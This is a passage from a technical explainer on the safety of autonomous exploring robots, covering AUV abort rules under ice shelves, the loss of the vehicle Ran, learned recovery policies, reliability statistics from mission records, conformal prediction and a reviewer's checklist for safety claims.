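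Nobody on Earth could have intervened, because the flight was over long before the data arrived. The software had only about 12 seconds between losing the features and reaching the ground. This hazard is therefore best dealt with before take-off, by checking whether the ground along the route has enough detail, as the rover drivers did when they chose where to point their cameras. A second way to measure speed would also help if it didn't depend on the same surface detail.

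NASA expects the findings to help designers of future aircraft for other worlds. The helicopter never flew again, but in December 2024 it was still sending weather and electronics data to Perseverance about once a week. It had made 72 flights, although its designers planned for no more than five.

### Abort rules under ice

AUVs usually have a simple emergency response in open water, which is to surface. Many are slightly buoyant, so they rise when their motors stop, and some can drop a weight to rise faster. At the surface, the vehicle can get a satellite position fix and call the ship.

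Under an ice shelf, the same response would leave the vehicle pressed against the ice, out of radio contact. The abort rules therefore have to send the vehicle towards open water while it can still move. The table gives typical responses, which each team has to adapt to its own vehicle.

| Problem | Open water | Under ice |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak | Drop the weight and surface | Head for open water at once and keep the weight |
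| Low energy | Surface and call the ship | Turn back early, switch off scientific instruments and travel at the most efficient speed |
| Large position error | Surface for a satellite fix | Head for the widest known exit, or follow an acoustic beacon if one is in range |
| Blocked route | Go up or around | Return along the outward track |
| Failure of the main computer | Drop the weight automatically | Let a simpler backup computer steer for home |
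| Nobody at the meeting point | Stay at the surface and keep calling | Surface only after confirming there is no ice overhead; otherwise go to a second meeting point |

Returning along the outward track is often the best choice because the vehicle has recently passed through that space without hitting anything. But the vehicle can't follow the track perfectly. With a position error of 0.5% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that goes 40 kilometres in and 40 back could end up 400 metres off, so it still needs its sonar to avoid obstacles.

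The same error affects the release of the emergency weight, which the software has to block under the ice and allow again in open water. If the software relies only on the estimated position, it could release the weight 400 metres too early and send the vehicle up under the shelf. A safer rule would also require the upward-looking sonar to detect open water.

Some rules will conflict. For example, a vehicle low on energy should take the shortest way home, but that route may cross ground it has never mapped. Engineers have to rank the rules before the dive and test combinations of faults as well as single ones. They should also set the alarms to go off early, because a missed alarm under ice can lead to the loss of the vehicle, while a false one may waste a day of science.

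People can intervene while the vehicle stays within acoustic range. In a 2026 survey of Greenland's glaciers, the British Antarctic Survey planned to use acoustic systems on two boats to track and control vehicles mapping a glacier's underwater face, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Sonardyne provides navigation support to BAS GIANT climate mission studying Greenland's glaciers*. A vehicle that travels far beneath an ice shelf soon leaves that range.

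### Ran: a loss without a cause

In 2022, Ran mapped the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica, travelling back and forth over 27 days. The Gothenburg researchers returned in January 2024 to repeat the survey, by which time Ran had made more than 40 under-ice missions (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). Ran completed one repeat dive under Dotson and then disappeared.

When Ran missed its meeting point, the ship broke off its journey home to join the search, which failed. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research programme that used Ran's data, quotes project leader Anna Wåhlin as saying Ran was very likely still deep under Dotson. It dates the loss to the first weekend of February, slightly later than the other accounts.

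Nobody knows what went wrong. Wåhlin told the University of Gothenburg that the team suspected Ran had run into trouble and that something had then prevented it from getting out. That would fit almost any failure, including a collision, a computer fault or a navigation error. The researchers recovered neither the vehicle nor a record of its final hours, so they can't say which fault its software detected, if any, or whether it tried to turn back.

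Autosub2's record before its loss gave limited reassurance. Forty successful missions in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of up to about 7% per mission, assuming all the missions were equally dangerous. After the loss, a board of inquiry could estimate probabilities for the possible causes, but such estimates are a poor substitute for data.

The University of Gothenburg has ordered a replacement, Ran II, for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says the new vehicle will have more robust decision support for emergencies and better navigation. Both upgrades make sense for any vehicle that works under ice, so they are not evidence that poor decisions or poor navigation caused the loss of the first Ran.

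A team can also plan for a vehicle not returning. While still in range of the ship or a receiver near the ice edge, the vehicle could send short acoustic messages giving its position, energy and active alarms. These would not cover the deepest part of a dive, but they might show whether trouble had started on the way in.

### Learning to return to the start

Researchers have tried to make robots less dependent on human rescuers by teaching them to undo their own actions. In an early example, *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues wanted to reduce how often a person had to put a learning robot back at its starting point.

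The robot learns two policies together. One performs the task, and the other, the *reset policy*, returns the robot to its starting conditions. The reset policy also estimates how well it could recover from each possible action. If the estimate for an action is below a set threshold, the software cancels the action before the robot takes it and starts the reset policy.

The estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so the method trains several estimators. Suppose an action gets recovery scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 from them, and the threshold is 0.7. A cautious rule cancels the action because one score is below the threshold, while a rule that uses the average, about 0.73, allows it.

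In simulated tasks, the method reduced the number of manual resets but did not eliminate them. The robot still had to get stuck sometimes to learn which actions it could not undo. A rover on Mars therefore can't learn this way without prior training, because no one is there to reset it. Engineers would first have to train it in simulation and on Earth, then decide whether that training had prepared it for the terrain on Mars.

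This kind of transfer can work well when the problem is mainly about the robot's own body. In *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter trained a four-legged robot in simulation to get up after a fall. The real robot succeeded more than 97% of the time in over 100 tests. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), He, Dong and colleagues did the same for a humanoid robot, which got up from its front and its back on surfaces including slopes and snow.

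A fallen robot on firm ground can usually try again if its first attempt to get up fails, but a rover in loose sand may dig itself deeper with each attempt. The sand's response is also harder to simulate than the robot's joints. The results for falls therefore don't show that a learned policy could have freed Spirit.

### Recovering and replanning on board

Several planning methods described earlier also let a robot respond to trouble by itself. In simulation, Lamarre and colleagues' lunar rover heads for sunlight after a fault, and Shinde and colleagues' robot narrows its safety margin when it gets stuck, which leads to more violations of the safety limit. On Mars, Perseverance's positioning software recovered from a corrupted image by repeating its calculation, though the fault was simple and the rover was parked.

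None of these systems had to work out an unknown mechanical fault. NASA tried that in space as early as 1999, when software called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. It diagnosed simulated faults and changed its plans in response. Partway through the test, a flaw in the software made it stop commanding the probe until the team intervened. Because fault-management software can itself fail, it needs an independent safe mode to fall back on.

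Diagnosis is difficult because the same symptom can have several causes, and some faults come and go. Spirit's right rear wheel stalled on 21 November 2009 but worked normally when engineers tested it three days later. It stalled again on 28 November, this time with high electrical resistance, which suggested a fault inside the wheel's drive. The engineers then tested a grinding tool that shared the wheel's motor controller. The tool seemed to work, so the controller was a less likely cause.

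Software can do this reasoning with probabilities. Suppose it starts with an 80% chance that the ground stopped the wheel and a 20% chance that the motor is failing. A normal test result has a 90% probability if the ground stopped the wheel and 50% if the motor has a fault that comes and goes. After a normal test, the chance of a motor fault falls to 0.10 / (0.72 + 0.10), or about 12%. Suppose a second stall with high resistance then occurs, which has a 2% probability if the ground is the cause and 60% if the motor is failing. The chance of a motor fault rises to about 81%.

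The calculation is easy, but it depends on probabilities that are hard to choose, and it can never identify a cause that is missing from the list. A robot also should not treat a diagnosis as final. Spirit's right front wheel stopped working in 2006, and the engineers generally regarded the failure as permanent. In December 2009, the wheel unexpectedly turned for about three and a half minutes before stopping again.

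### When the robot should try to free itself

The engineers also have to decide in advance how many times a robot may try to recover before it waits for people. The limit depends on how the attempts could affect the chances of a later rescue.

Suppose a rover is stuck, and people would have a 90% chance of freeing it where it is. If it digs itself deeper, their chance falls to 60%. Trying once to back out has a 70% chance of freeing the rover, a 20% chance of digging it deeper and a 10% chance of changing nothing. The total chance of escape is then 0.70 + (0.20 × 0.60) + (0.10 × 0.90) = 91%, about the same as waiting for help. The attempt may still be worthwhile because it could save weeks of work.

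A second attempt is usually less promising, because whatever made the first fail is probably still there. If the first changed nothing and the second has a 20% chance of success and a 50% chance of digging the rover deeper, the total falls to 0.20 + (0.50 × 0.60) + (0.30 × 0.90) = 77%, so the rover should now wait. A sensible rule for soft sand might therefore allow one short drive back along the rover's own tracks, with a strict limit on sinking, and then require the rover to stop.

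An AUV stuck under ice has almost no chance of getting help by waiting, so even a poor attempt at escape may be better than none. Its software should keep trying different ways out while it has energy, starting with those that don't rule out the others.

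## Testing the system and judging its safety claims

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a mission usually gets a record of past missions, a mathematical guarantee, and results from simulations and field trials. The reviewer can use fairly simple arithmetic to work out how far each kind of evidence supports the claim that the robot explores safely.

### What a clean record proves

If a vehicle has the same probability p of loss on every mission, and the missions are independent, its chance of completing n missions without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest loss rate that is still plausible after a clean record, the reviewer sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

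p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 missions in a row without a loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the loss rate per mission, p, is 7.2%. Here, "95% confidence" means that a vehicle with a higher loss rate would complete all 40 missions less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.2%. The quick approximation 3/n, where n is the number of missions, gives 7.5%.

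The same equation gives n, the number of missions a team must complete without a loss to support a safety claim. Kalra and Paddock write it in *Driving to Safety* as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of surviving one mission. To show a loss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 missions without a loss. If it loses one vehicle, it needs 473 missions in total.

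Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night, so they conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence. Exploring robots have the same problem, though the numbers are much smaller. Even 299 missions is about four times Ingenuity's 72 flights.

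Ran's operators relied partly on a clean record. "Experience from over 40 missions below ice gave us confidence", project leader Anna Wåhlin said in a statement published by the National Oceanography Centre after the vehicle vanished. The record ruled out very high loss rates, but a vehicle with a 5% chance of loss per mission would still complete 40 missions 13% of the time, and one with a 2% chance would do so 45% of the time. Risk also accumulates over a campaign, so a 7% chance of loss per dive becomes a 44% chance over eight dives.

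Counting kilometres instead of missions does not add evidence. Ran travelled about 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 2022. By the same formula, 1,000 kilometres without a loss are consistent with a loss rate of up to 0.3% per kilometre, or a 26% chance of loss over a 100-kilometre dive. Ten 100-kilometre dives without a loss give the same 26% limit.

### When missions are not independent or similar

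Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A sudden change in conditions can cause several mistakes in a row, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and the surroundings can become steadily harsher. If a vehicle's 40 missions came from eight expeditions of five dives each, and the ice and currents decided the outcome of all five dives in an expedition together, the record would amount to only eight trials, and the limit would rise from 7% to 31%.

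Salako and Zhao also found that a long clean record can eventually make a reviewer less confident. In an extreme example, a reviewer thinks two explanations are equally likely. In the first, the vehicle has an independent 1% chance of loss on every mission. In the second, 30% of sites would destroy it on the first dive and the rest are harmless. The vehicle then completes 300 missions at one site. This record has a 5% probability under the first explanation and 70% under the second, so the reviewer should now think the second is about 93% likely. The 300 missions show that this site is harmless but are little evidence that the next one is.

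The reviewer needs good reasons for confidence before the trials begin, such as an analysis of the design. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

Exploration missions also become less similar over time, because a team that succeeds usually goes somewhere harder next. A major software change is another reason to restart the count, unless the team can show that it doesn't affect safety.

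Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence because they are more common than losses. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a team needs to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 near misses to estimate their rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence. If a rover exceeds its slip limit about once every 500 metres, it would have to drive about 48 kilometres to produce that many. The reviewer still needs to know how often a near miss would become a loss. Experts estimated this by judgment for Autosub3's survival curve.

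### Checking the confidence intervals

A team can test its confidence intervals without losing a robot, by comparing the predictions in the mission log with later measurements. A thorough test takes three more steps:

1. Repeat the comparison for 50%, 80% and 95% intervals, because a model can be right at one level and wrong at another.
2. Count misses on the dangerous side separately. Ground that is flatter than predicted does no harm.
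3. Calculate the results for each type of terrain as well as for the whole map.

The last step matters because a good average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a rover checks 900 cells of firm ground and 100 of sand. Its 95% intervals contain the true slip in 882 of the firm cells and 68 of the sandy ones. Overall coverage is 95%, as intended, but the intervals miss the true slip in almost a third of the sandy cells. The rover also needs enough data from sand to detect this. Ten sandy cells without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%, and it takes 59 such cells to bring that limit below 5%.

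When each cell of a map has a 95% interval, the chance that every interval contains the true value is below 95%, because a robot that visits many cells has many chances to find one where the interval is wrong. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested intervals of two standard deviations on 100 random smooth functions, with 10,000 sets of measurements for each. On average, the true function fell outside its interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the intervals must have failed very often for some functions and rarely for others.

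Errors in neighbouring cells also tend to be correlated. *ProTerrain* (2025) found that modelling this correlation made predictions of a robot's path more accurate and better calibrated. It left epistemic uncertainty, the kind that matters most on unfamiliar terrain, to future work.

### Correcting the intervals with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from a model's actual errors, without assuming a bell curve. Muenprasitivej, Zhao and Chou (2025), in *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis*, use the *split* version, which works as follows:

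1. Divide the measurements into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model, such as a Gaussian process, to the training set only.
3. Calculate the size of the model's error at each of the k calibration points, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a failure rate δ, take the error in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. Use that error as the distance the interval extends each way from any new prediction.

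Suppose a rover's slope predictions for 19 calibration cells have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 4.2 and 6.8 degrees. The model's 95% interval is ±3 degrees, but only 16 of the 19 errors (84%) fall within it. The corrected interval uses the error at rank (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, counting from the smallest, which makes it ±6.8 degrees. A cell with a predicted slope of 20 degrees passes a 25-degree limit with the original interval, which reaches 23 degrees, but fails with the corrected one, which reaches 26.8.

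The method works because, if the new cell is like the calibration cells, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has only a one-in-20 chance of being the largest. With 19 calibration cells, the method can't support a 99% interval, because it would have to use the 20th-smallest error and there are only 19. A 99% interval requires at least 99 calibration cells, and the one-in-100,000 limit from the earlier risk budget would require at least 99,999.

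The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the calibration cells and the new cell would make no statistical difference. A robot that calibrates on firm ground and then drives onto sand breaks this condition. So does one that measures the safest-looking cells first. The basic method also gives every cell an interval of the same width, even far from the robot's data. Engineers can reduce this problem by dividing each error by the model's standard deviation before sorting. They can also calibrate each type of terrain separately, if they have enough measurements of each.

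Muenprasitivej and colleagues tested their method on a simulated two-legged robot, which could take a step only if the predicted change in height plus the conformal margin was within the robot's limit. They aimed for intervals that would contain the true height 85% of the time. On one terrain, the intervals did so 85.85% of the time with the full system, but only 80.69% and 81.62% of the time with two other controllers. The controllers led the robot over different footholds, which may explain the difference.

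Even 85% is a low target for a robot that takes many steps. The researchers assume the steps are independent, which gives a 20% chance that all of ten steps stay within the guarantee (0.85¹⁰). They justify the assumption because the robot measures its foot height again after each step, but neighbouring footholds can still share an error in the map. A step outside the guarantee does not necessarily cause a fall.

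*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes another version, which widens the intervals after each safety violation and narrows them slightly after each safe action. With a target violation rate of 5%, one violation widens the intervals as much as 19 safe actions narrow them. This limits the average violation rate over time, but the robot has to survive the violations to learn from them. The method could therefore work for keeping slip under a limit with a generous margin, but not for keeping a robot away from the edge of a cliff.

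### The ladder of tests

Simulation on real elevation data is the cheapest stage of testing, and the simulated rover can crash any number of times. But it can't fall into a hole that is missing from the map. The papers on SafeMDP, GoOSE and SNO-MDP test them only on such maps, so they don't measure the gap between simulation and the field.

A robot can fall short of its calculated performance even in simulation. Muenprasitivej and colleagues calculated a range of movement that their robot should stay within on at least 85% of steps. In a detailed physics simulation, it did so on 84.94% of steps on one terrain but only about 77% on the other two. Their calculation did not account for the difference between their simplified walking model and the full robot. The gap was smaller for ACE, Perseverance's path checker, whose predicted ranges should always have held and did hold 98.74% of the time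 in real driving on Earth.

Tests in laboratory soil add physical contact between wheel and ground, but they are useful only if the soil behaves like the soil at the site. The first sand that Opportunity's engineers tried made the rover's escape look far easier than it was. The measuring tool matters too, since the walking robot in Liu and colleagues' test bed measured packed soil at only about a third of its actual strength.

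Desert and cave trials add distance, changing light and hazards nobody placed on purpose, and they can reveal problems that short tests miss. Zuo and colleagues, who tested ProTrav outdoors, acknowledge that sparse measurements may miss small pits and that the estimated risk of the same ground can fluctuate as new data arrive. But a desert on Earth can't reproduce the gravity of another planet or moon, and people are usually close enough to step in.

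Testing during the mission itself provides the right conditions but few trials, and losing the vehicle can destroy the evidence, as happened with Ran. Teams can reduce the risk by running new software without using its results, as Perseverance's team did with the positioning system. They can also check commands beforehand on a digital twin, but this doesn't test them on the real ground.

### JPL's desert trials in 2026

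JPL has taken its prototype rover ERNEST through all the stages on Earth. JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) describes how engineers first built two smaller prototypes and compared 11 suspension designs on slopes of imitation lunar soil. ERNEST is 1.2 metres long and can lift each of its four wheels over obstacles. The team trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that used measurements of how the real hardware responded to different ground. The simulator sometimes completed thousands of hours of tests in a weekend. The rover then drove itself across sand ripples, rubble, steps and steep slopes in JPL's outdoor test yard.

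In March 2026, ERNEST drove for 37 hours over seven days and covered about 26 kilometres in California's Colorado Desert. It reached 1 kilometre per hour, about ten times the top speed at which NASA's current Mars rovers can navigate. The engineers also drove it at dusk, dawn and night to imitate the long shadows near the Moon's poles, according to JPL's *Desert Field Test With NASA Advanced Rover Prototype* (2026).

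The trial is good evidence that the rover can drive long distances at this speed in varied light, but weaker evidence that it can explore unknown ground safely. The US Bureau of Land Management, which manages the site, reports that ERNEST had a detailed map and navigation targets in advance, though it chose its own routes (BLM, 2026). Engineers followed the rover, and JPL describes their involvement as "minimal intervention" but doesn't say how many times they intervened. JPL is also only starting to combine the rover's learned climbing skills with long-range navigation, so the distance driven is little evidence of how well the two would work together.

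Even if nobody had intervened over the 26 kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as one intervention every 9 kilometres, at 95% confidence. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) describes a proposed lunar rover that would drive 2,000 kilometres. At the intervention rate above, the rover would need help about 230 times. To show a rate below one intervention per 2,000 kilometres, ERNEST would have to drive about 6,000 kilometres without one. At its average speed in the desert, that would take almost a year of non-stop driving.

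A count of interventions is more useful if the team also works out what would have happened without them. Kalra and Paddock note that developers of self-driving cars do this after a test driver takes over. A rover team could replay each incident in simulation without the intervention and report how many times the rover would have been damaged or trapped.

### What each method guarantees

The guarantees in the table hold only if the assumptions beside them do.

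| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel's return policies | At least a chosen chance of getting back to the last planning point | Correct beliefs about the terrain and the vehicle | Simulation on a Martian height map |
| SafeMDP | With high probability, no unsafe cells and always a way back | Safe start, one result per command, known limits on how sharply the ground varies | Simulation on a Martian height map, without the theorem's interval width |
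| GoOSE | Similar to SafeMDP, while testing only what the goal requires | Similar to SafeMDP | Simulation on height maps of 16 Martian sites, with a fixed interval width |
| SNO-MDP | With high probability, no unsafe cells; near-best reward with the first stopping rule | Similar to SafeMDP, plus a smoothly varying reward | Simulation on a Martian height map |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, with the return test | A way back from every place a move could lead | A complete list of outcomes, reliable intervals, known Lipschitz constant | Simulation in eight environments |
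| CoLSafe-MDP | With high probability, no unsafe cells | Known Lipschitz constant and size of sensor errors | Simulation on a Martian height map |
| Lamarre and colleagues' recovery policies | A limit on the chance of failing to reach a safe haven | Known fault rate, reliable orbital maps | Simulation of lunar missions |
| STEP | None for the whole mission; it limits risk by minimising CVaR | Bell-curve errors, ground that doesn't change | Real robots in caves, a subway and the final of an underground competition |
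| FASTER | A stopping path inside observed free space | Accurate map, nothing moves | Real drones with external position tracking |
| gatekeeper | A backup path that ends in a safe set | Sensors never mark unsafe space as safe, limited disturbances | Real quadrotor among obstacles sensed in flight |
| Reachability | An escape action from every state outside the marked set | Accurate vehicle model, limited disturbances | Real quadrotor and small wheeled robot |
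| Predictive control, including *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* | With high probability, every plan ends where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe | Reliable intervals, a suitable terminal set | Simulated car and pendulums |
| AutoNav with ACE | Tilt and clearance within limits; no protection against soft sand | Small errors in the height map | Many kilometres on Mars |

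A reviewer should check whether the tests used the settings that the theorem requires. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and related algorithms had used a guess instead of the theoretically justified interval width. A year later, Shinde and colleagues still described a fixed multiplier as sufficient, citing earlier work.

A method that uses the right formula can still be unsafe if its inputs are wrong. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in none of 10,000 runs when it had the correct bound on how sharply the function varied. With a bound a quarter as large, it broke the limit in 1,338 runs, although the theorem's nominal failure rate was 1%. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) also notes that the guarantee depends on the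 choice of kernel, its settings and the assumptions about sensor error.

### Questions for the reviewer

Any answer in the right-hand column should lead the reviewer to reject the claim as it stands. The reviewer may still approve a smaller claim, such as one that covers a drive to the crater rim but not a descent to the floor.

| Question | Answer that should cause rejection |
|---|---|
| What counts as a loss, and what chance of it did the owners accept for the whole mission? | "We haven't lost one yet", or a limit that the team chose after seeing its own estimate |
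| How many independent missions has this version completed on similar ground? | A total that includes easier sites or older software, or counts every step of one drive as a separate trial |
| How often did people intervene, and what would have happened otherwise? | "Rarely", with no count |
| Did the tests use the interval width that the guarantee requires? | "No, but our value works in practice", from a team that still cites the theorem |
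| Where did the limit on how sharply the terrain varies come from? | Measurements from only the gentle ground the robot had already visited, or the simulator's true values |
| How often did the truth fall on the dangerous side of the interval on the worst type of terrain? | A single average for all terrain |
| Which hazards can the sensors or the model not detect? | "None" |
| Can the robot get back, or reach another refuge, with its remaining energy and its current position error? | "Every cell on the route is safe" |
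| What does the robot do when no plan passes the safety check? | It relaxes the check until one passes, even where it could safely wait |
| Could the test have revealed an unsafe system? | The simulator judges safety using the same map and assumptions as the planner |
| If the robot disappears, what data will the team have? | Only the data it would have brought back |
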